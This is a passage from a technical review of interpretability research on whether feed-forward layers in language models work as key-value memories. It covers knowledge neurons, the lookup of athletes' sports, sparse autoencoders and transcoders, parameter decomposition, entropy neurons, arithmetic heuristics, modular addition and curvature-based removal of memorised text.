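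In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" either agrees with its noun or doesn't. In BERT, the search identified two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". It found neither neuron for combinations of the opposite number. Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely.

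Grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers. Two of Niu and colleagues' three measures of concentration depend on the adjustable threshold, which favours small groups whatever the task. The third compares attribution scores across prompts without a threshold, and grammar and facts fell in the same range on that measure too.

Niu and colleagues also object that changing these neurons often fails to change the model's answer. Switching off the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices in the grammar tests. They cite earlier tests in which editing a fact's knowledge neurons produced the requested answer between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and the data. The plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often goes with a plural.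 They take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons store a fact and determine the answer, but much weaker evidence against treating individual neurons as entries. The plural neuron has a consistent trigger and a consistent effect on a whole class of words, much as the per-neuron reading predicts, although it does not store a fact. The low rate of reversed choices is also unsurprising if hundreds of other neurons contribute to each choice.

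Niu and colleagues also found that entries are narrow in the associative-memory reading. After they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Since ROME computes its key from the words of the subject, a synonym can produce a key too different to retrieve the new value.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

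Finding influential neurons doesn't explain how they produce the answer. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain one lookup completely, namely how the language model Pythia 2.8B connects about 1,500 athletes with baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the computation to five feed-forward layers (layers 2 to 6), whose input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. With everything else removed, these layers still led to the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

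The sum makes the task hard. The model should connect Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without doing the same for Michael Duncan. A neuron's dot product with a sum of two vectors is the sum of two dot products, so the readings for the four names satisfy

(Michael Jordan) + (Tim Duncan) = (Michael Duncan) + (Tim Jordan).

If both terms on the left are above some threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. So a single neuron that reads the names directly cannot pick out exactly the basketball players.

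A neuron can, however, detect one full name by acting as a logical AND. The coefficient ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 for the first name Michael and j is 1 for the surname Jordan, is positive only when both are present. The team tested the hypothesis that many such neurons work side by side, each covering several athletes and each supplying every known fact about them. Three predictions failed:

- The layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them did clear damage, especially the connections from layer 2.
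- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team measured how much each neuron affected nine facts about Michael Jordan, and the effects were nearly uncorrelated from fact to fact, except for two that were both years.
- The neurons that affect the answer most directly should compute the AND themselves. The team measured this by how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to each half would predict. For the typical neuron, the activation function supplied only about 23% of this excess, and the rest had already come from earlier layers.

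The team's second hypothesis, which they call hash and lookup, resembles an associative memory. Early layers would turn each name into a vector nearly at right angles to those of all other names, which removes the overlap that causes crosstalk, and later layers would map these vectors to sports. In the pure form of this hypothesis, the early layers should carry no information about sport. But a simple classifier trained on the residual stream predicted the sport better and better from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also treated the names of real athletes differently from made-up combinations. They did, however, break up the additive structure of the names by 60% to 70% on the team's measure. The team rejected the pure hypothesis. They found it very hard to test a weaker version in which the two stages overlap.

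One neuron in layer 5 did stand out, with a higher coefficient for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its coefficient with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right sport only from about 0.85 to 0.75.

The baseball neuron falls short of a clean entry in two other ways. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it partly strengthens a signal already in the residual stream. It also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". Its entry, if it has one, is for baseball players as a class, mixed with unrelated text. The team judged that they had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. They studied only one lookup in one model, but they chose it for its simplicity, and single neurons explained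 little of it.

### Neurons compared with learned features

If the entries are directions that do not line up with neurons, a separate network such as a sparse autoencoder might find them. Another such network is the transcoder, which has the form of a feed-forward layer with its own keys and values. It learns to predict the original layer's output from that layer's input while keeping few hidden units active. Ye and colleagues asked whether the features from such networks are better than the original layer's neurons.

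They ran a set of automatic tests called SAEBench on five models. The table gives the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For the explanation score, a language model summarises what activates a feature and then uses the summary to predict which other texts will activate it. The probing score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses a few features to detect a property such as sentiment. The separation score measures how well a property such as gender can be removed without disturbing another that usually occurs with it, such as profession. A perfect score on each is 1. The last column gives the share of the variance in the layer's output that the features reproduce.

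| Source of features | Explanation | Probing | Separation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Ten largest coefficients only | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.045 | 16% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.170 | 70% |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.104 | 64% |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.004 | 100% |

Neurons did better on one further test, of whether a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split over several features. The autoencoder split concepts to some extent, and the neurons hardly did. Editing features to change one attribute of an entity succeeded about 1% of the time or less with every method. Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders and transcoders offer only limited advantages over neurons, and that later work should use neurons as a baseline.

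The difference between the "comparable" scores looks small on a scale from 0 to 1 but much larger as a share of what training adds. The untrained model's neurons have an explanation score of 0.679, so most of each score in that column does not come from anything the model has learned. Measured from this baseline, the trained neurons gain 0.031 and the autoencoder's features gain 0.103, more than three times as much. In layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the gains are 0.095 for neurons and 0.161 for the autoencoder.

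Keeping only the ten largest coefficients for each token raised the neurons' explanation score from 0.710 to 0.772, almost to the autoencoder's level, without changing any direction. This suggests that some of the autoencoder's advantage comes from having few active coefficients per token. Weak activations may be hard to explain, but ignoring them leaves most of what the layer computes unexplained.

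Ye and colleagues also checked features by hand. One of them read the ten texts that most activated each of 200 features, 50 from each source, without knowing which source a feature came from. The annotator classed a feature as superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and conceptual if it responded to a broader idea such as a topic.

| Source of features | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
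|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten largest coefficients only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

By this test, 72% of neurons and 70% of autoencoder features have no clear meaning. With 50 features of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the autoencoder. The transcoder's lead over the neurons is too large to be explained by sampling error, although most of it comes from superficial features. The larger weakness is that one person, an author of the study, made every judgement. Annotators can differ widely in how readily they see patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. The hand check also included no features from an untrained model, so it has no baseline.

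The results differ sharply from those of Geva and colleagues, whose annotators found a pattern for every key they examined. The two figures do not directly conflict, because those annotators needed only 3 of 25 texts to share a pattern and the models were different. But the comparison shows how much the share of "readable" neurons depends on the standard used.

Similar scores could mean that the methods find the same features. To check this, Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's value and the transcoder's output vectors. They counted a pair as aligned if its similarity was above 0.9, and a neuron or transcoder feature as unaligned if its best match was below 0.3. Only 527 neurons (5.7%) had an aligned transcoder feature, and 41% were unaligned. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 66% were unaligned.

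They suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' mixed contents into simpler parts, or that it may have created features that the layer does not use. Created features are a real risk, since autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Superposition makes splitting plausible too. If a feature's output vector is the sum of 12 value vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, its cosine with each of them is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A feature that 12 neurons produce together would therefore count as unaligned, even if the transcoder had found it correctly.

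The same kind of hand check found a meaning for 23 of 50 features that neurons and the transcoder shared, but for only 9 of 50 neurons without a close match. A minority of neurons thus look like single-neuron entries, which the transcoder finds independently. For the rest, the study does not establish whether the entries are groups of neurons or the transcoder's alternatives are artefacts.

### Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

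Autoencoders and transcoders can learn features that the model itself doesn't use, because they are separate networks. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights. The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it, aiming to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few of them as possible for each input. The method needed so much computation and such careful tuning that it suited only very small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation, is less sensitive to its settings, and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

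A successor reached a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

W ≈ Σ_c w_c r_cᵀ,

in which r_c reads from the matrix's input and w_c is what the part writes. This has the form of Kohonen's memory, with r_c as a key and w_c as its value. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

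Such a split is never unique, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It trains a helper network to estimate how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. Removing a part with importance 0, wholly or partly and together with any other unimportant parts, must not change the model's output. Training tests random combinations of these removals, as well as combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. It also penalises importance, more heavily for parts that are important on many tokens.

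The method allows either reading of a feed-forward layer. In the second matrix, each part's vector r_c has one number per neuron. The part is a per-neuron entry if only one of these numbers is nonzero, and a direction across a group of neurons, as in an associative memory, if many are. Parts of the first matrix read a direction in the residual stream and write to one or several neurons.

The decomposition used 9,972 of its 38,912 available parts across the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and about 205 for an average token. The total is smaller than the model's 12,288 feed-forward neurons, which is surprising if features greatly outnumber neurons. But the decomposition is incomplete. Keeping only the parts with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some decompositions also contained parts that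 seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was positive and one when it was negative, much like a bilinear neuron. Counting parts may therefore undercount entries.

The requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination also holds only approximately. The most damaging combination found after 20 search steps changed the model's predictions moderately (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original), and the one found after 160 steps destroyed them (25.3). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but this result is far from complete robustness.

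The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model. When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition lost less accuracy than the transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the decomposition did better on objectives it had not been trained on. The researchers also had a language model pick the odd one out among a feature's example texts. It did about equally well for both methods once they ignored parts with an importance below 0.1.

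The clearest difference was in how many entries each method used when more were available. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available parts, and each used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them by a slightly different count. The transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given, often by dividing one feature into several narrower ones. If a layer has a definite set of entries, a good method should find about the same number however many are available. The decomposition passes this test on one small model, but it remains open whether repeated runs find the same parts and whether the count stays stable in models thousands of times larger.

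## Lookup, computation and the meaning of memory

Methods that search for a layer's entries in neurons, groups of neurons or directions assume that the layer is a memory. The formula Σ f(k_i · x) v_i does not show this by itself, because every network with two matrices and an activation function between them has this form, even an untrained one. On Ye and colleagues' explanation test, the neurons of an untrained model scored close to trained ones.

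### What the form allows

A ReLU layer with two neurons can copy its input. If the input is a single number x, the keys are 1 and −1, and the values are 1 and −1, the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. By the formula, this layer is a key-value memory with two entries, but it holds no information about anything. If the second value is 1 instead, the layer computes the absolute value of x. With enough neurons and with bias terms, a ReLU layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the key-value form places almost no restriction on what a layer computes.

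Other layers of the same general form are certainly memories, because someone deliberately stored the contents in them. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, shows how to store chosen facts without training. The method draws two random matrices, A and G, and turns an input x into the activation key φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For stored keys k_i with values v_i, the layer's output matrix is a scaled sum of outer products, Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ. With many neurons, the output is close to a multiple of Σ_i (k_i · x)² v_i, so a stored key returns mostly its own value.

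*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) treats storage as an event in which each input adds one outer product to the matrix linking keys to values. Keys encode addresses, values encode contents, and the matrix starts at zero. Training a feed-forward layer also adds outer products to its matrices, as Irie and colleagues showed, but each one contains an error signal rather than content that someone chose to store.

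A dictionary or a database has four properties that the formula does not guarantee:

- Few entries are active at once.
- People can change one entry without disturbing the others.
- The contents are specific to what went in, as a birthplace is and a rule of grammar is not.
- A matching key returns the same content in every context.

Feed-forward layers meet these conditions to different degrees. The share of active neurons ranges from about half to under 3%, but even at the low end a layer usually combines dozens of values.

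One ROME edit can change a single fact while mostly sparing similar subjects, but long sequences of such edits wreck the model. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) builds feed-forward blocks that store sets of facts, and edits the facts by swapping whole blocks rather than changing them individually. There is a trade-off between how many facts a block holds and how well the transformer can use them.

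If a memory must have specific contents, "specific" should mean that the contents apply to few inputs. Dependence on the training data is too weak a criterion, because every trained weight meets it. One test is whether the network fails on inputs that were absent from training, as a lookup table fails on inputs that have no row.

A neuron's value is the same vector in every text, so the condition about context is trivially met in one sense. Evidence is still needed that the value has the same effect on the prediction each time, and that different wordings of a question reach the same entry. ROME's edits carried over to most rephrased prompts, but Niu and colleagues' example of "toothache" and "tooth pain" shows that a synonym can miss the entry.

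### A recalled fact

The word "memory" fits well when a model looks up an athlete's sport. Little about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so the answer has to come from training. In the series that includes the athlete study, Google DeepMind researchers distinguish memorisation problems from other learning problems when explaining how models solve them.

The task therefore requires stored information, but this does not show how the layers store it. In the athlete study, the team found nothing like one entry per athlete, so a model can perform a lookup without a readable table.

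### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons have values that change every token's score by nearly the same amount. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons of this kind that have unusually large output weights in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding the same number to every score has no effect after softmax, so these neurons should hardly matter, yet their weights stayed large even though the model was trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not help. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

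Entropy neurons act through the final layer normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions have almost no direct effect on the output scores, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. This lengthens the stream vector, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the scores move closer together.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, two tokens have the output vectors (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, as Llama's does. The stream (2, 1, 0) gives the first token a probability of 0.91. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 4), the first token still ranks higher, but its probability falls to 0.76.

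To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

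One of the six, neuron 2378, responds strongly to repetition. When a text repeats a passage, the model can copy the earlier continuation and assigns very high probability to its top predictions. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. Limiting the neuron's activation on the copy to its average on the first passage reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron normally raises the entropy, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right and prevents a large loss when it is wrong. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation nearly to its level on the first passage.

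The neuron's key therefore matches a recognisable pattern in the text, as Geva and colleagues proposed, but its value weakens whatever the rest of the model predicts instead of supplying a continuation of that pattern. Ranking tokens by the value would not show this effect, because the ranking leaves out the normalisation.

The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Neuron 417 in the last layer of a Pythia model with 410 million weights moves the predictions toward plain token frequency, even though its value lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This happens because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. Someone who read only the value would wrongly conclude that the neuron moves the predictions away from token frequency.

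These cases limit the claim about values more than the claim about keys. They are few, though, and they come from the last layer, where neurons most directly affect the normalisation before the output.

### Arithmetic by many rough rules

A language model that answers "226 − 68 =" might have memorised the answer, or it might follow a procedure such as subtracting digit by digit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind such answers in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, each number up to 1,000 is one token, so a prompt has four tokens and the answer has one.

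The researchers replaced the activations of whole layers and attention heads with activations from a different arithmetic problem and measured the change in the answer's probability. They found that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers from about layer 16 onward produce the answer. In each of these layers, 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for correct answers when the researchers fixed the others at their average activations.

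Nikankin and colleagues then applied the key-value reading directly. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and ranked the number tokens by how much the neuron's value raises each one's score. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the scores of the tokens for those results. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even, and their values often hold information for later layers instead of answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons per operator to at least one such rule.

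Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one rule adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result ending in 8, and a third to every result from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets three points.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause its mistakes. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

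About 500,000 additions of whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000, so the 3,200 neurons cannot be a table with one sum per neuron. But they fit the reading of each neuron as a key-value memory unusually well. Their keys match describable patterns, and in many cases their values favour the matching answers.

The rules may still depend on the notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy depended on the format. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of the multiplications written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

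The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format, took the top 100 to 500 per layer, and kept those that appeared in all three rankings. These shared neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the correct answer's score on addition and subtraction. Switching them off damaged the answers quickly, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

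They conclude that failures come mostly from different activations of one shared set of neurons. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. The copied activations come from the layers and the token where the model produces its answer, so they already contain much of the right answer. Copying them could repair a failed prompt even if the model normally relied on other neurons for that format.

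Only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same rule classification in all three formats, with 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. The sets of rules assigned to a neuron still overlapped well above chance, by an average of 0.75 between pairs of formats on a scale from 0 to 1. So the same neurons take part in every format, but what activates them depends partly on the format.

### Modular addition by waves

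In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer nearly all the others.

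The network treats numbers as angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For addition modulo 113, the network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

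and a similar one for the sine. The score of each possible answer c is then proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With one value of w, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five values, called key frequencies, and adds the waves. The waves all peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

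Several measurements support this account. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic function of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing the activations of all 433 with these functions raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions that hold the sines and cosines of the five frequencies made the network do worse than guessing.

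Each neuron still has a key and a value. Its key responds to a wave pattern over pairs of numbers, and its value raises and lowers the scores of all 113 answers in another wave. The pairs that activate a neuron most have no common sum, and no neuron raises one answer's score much above those of its close competitors. The correct answer stands out only after the neurons' waves are added together.

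This network also acted as a memory early in training. Until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), it learned the training pairs but failed on new ones. Nanda and colleagues tracked the shift away from memorising by removing the five frequencies from the scores and measuring the loss on training pairs. At first this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was not yet relying on those frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it rose, as the network came to depend on them. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised solution, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Without weight decay or some similar pressure toward small weights, the network never learned to generalise.

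The key-value formula held equally well for the network that recited training pairs and for the one that added.

The transformer's attention layer does part of this computation, but a network can learn the waves without attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how they emerge in a plain two-layer network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. It also reports that one-layer feed-forward networks used every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Nikankin and colleagues, who found many kinds of rules in general-purpose language models, consider it unclear whether such findings extend to those models.

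### Separating memorising weights from general ones

If a network can hold both memorised items and general mechanisms, it may be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes slightly in either direction.

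Their argument is that a direction in the weights that matters for one memorised text can be very sharp for that text and still look flat on average over many texts. Suppose one direction matters for each of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is also 1. Another direction matters for only one memorised text, with a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the rest, so its average is only 0.1. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, the company's plain-language account of the work, makes the same point about weights that matter for very few examples.

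To estimate curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each feed-forward matrix W, they recorded the inputs and the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs. The main directions of the inputs, v_j, and of the gradients, u_i, allow W to be written as

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ.

Each term reads the direction v_j and writes the direction u_i, like one pair in a linear associative memory. Its estimated curvature is the strength of v_j among the inputs times the strength of u_i among the gradients. The edit keeps the highest-curvature terms that together make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest.

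The researchers could test the edit cleanly on an image classifier because they had given 10% of its training images random labels, which the network could only memorize. With the edit, the share of these images for which it gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The researchers used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They collected passages that it could reproduce exactly from their opening words, and a separate set of famous quotations. They edited layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The table compares the result with two other methods. One uses singular value decomposition to find and delete the smallest components of the weight matrices. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch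 off.

| Measure | No edit | Curvature edit | Singular-value edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation, including of quotations not used to tune it, though perplexity rose by a fifth. The singular-value edit did about as well at this size without using curvature. The result therefore shows that deleting minor components of the weights can suppress recitation, but it is weaker evidence that curvature is what identifies those components. In the 1-billion-weight version, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations, with 27.7% recited against 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

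The edit changed only the gate and up projections, which hold each neuron's two input vectors, and left the values in the second matrix unchanged. In key-value terms, the model lost its recitations because its neurons responded differently to the text.

Merullo and colleagues then measured what else the model lost.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
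| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The fall in accuracy on factual questions fits the idea that facts sit in weights that few texts use. Accuracy changed little for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original level for companies' chief executives. The ordering of relations by frequency is rough because it comes from measurements on an earlier OLMo model, but the pattern suggests that common facts depend partly on directions that many other inputs also use.

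The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or exact calculation may need precise directions that are used for little else. The edit cannot distinguish these explanations, because it detects how widely the model uses a direction, not what for. Nikankin and colleagues' rules would fit a third possibility, in which the model uses each direction for many sums but for almost no other kind of text.

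The memorising and general weights also overlap. At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, but both kinds of text use these directions. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

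### Lookup and computation as a matter of degree

A defender of the memory reading can accept all of this and reply that a large table of soft rules can carry out a computation. People used to multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms in a printed table, adding them and finding the number whose logarithm was the sum. On this view, the arithmetic neurons are entries whose keys match ranges and endings instead of names. Nikankin and colleagues come close to this position. In their summary, they deny that the models use either robust algorithms or memorisation, yet they describe the mechanism as "a combination of many memorized rules".

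The reply is persuasive, because the difference between lookup and computation does seem gradual. A strict table for addition modulo 113 would need 12,769 entries and have no answer for a missing pair. The trained network has 512 neurons and answers about 8,900 pairs that were not in its training data. Tables whose entries each cover more than one input fall between these extremes. In the Hazy Research construction, an input with a dot product of 0.6 with each of two stored keys gets back 0.36 of each value. This blend is a generalisation if the right answer lies between the two values, but it is an error if the input should have had its own answer.

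The word "memory" predicts less if it covers any sum of weighted values. If a layer is a memory in the strict sense, the model should fail on items it has not stored, deleting one entry should harm few inputs, and changing one entry should not affect the others. None of these predictions follows from the broad sense. The layer that copies its input would count as a memory, and so would the modular addition network, although that network answers new pairs and removing any one of its five frequencies raises the loss sharply.

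The strict predictions can still be tested for each kind of input, and the results differ. The curvature edit did the damage expected for chief executives if the model stored each fact in little-used weights, but it did almost none for the largest cities of countries, which are equally factual.
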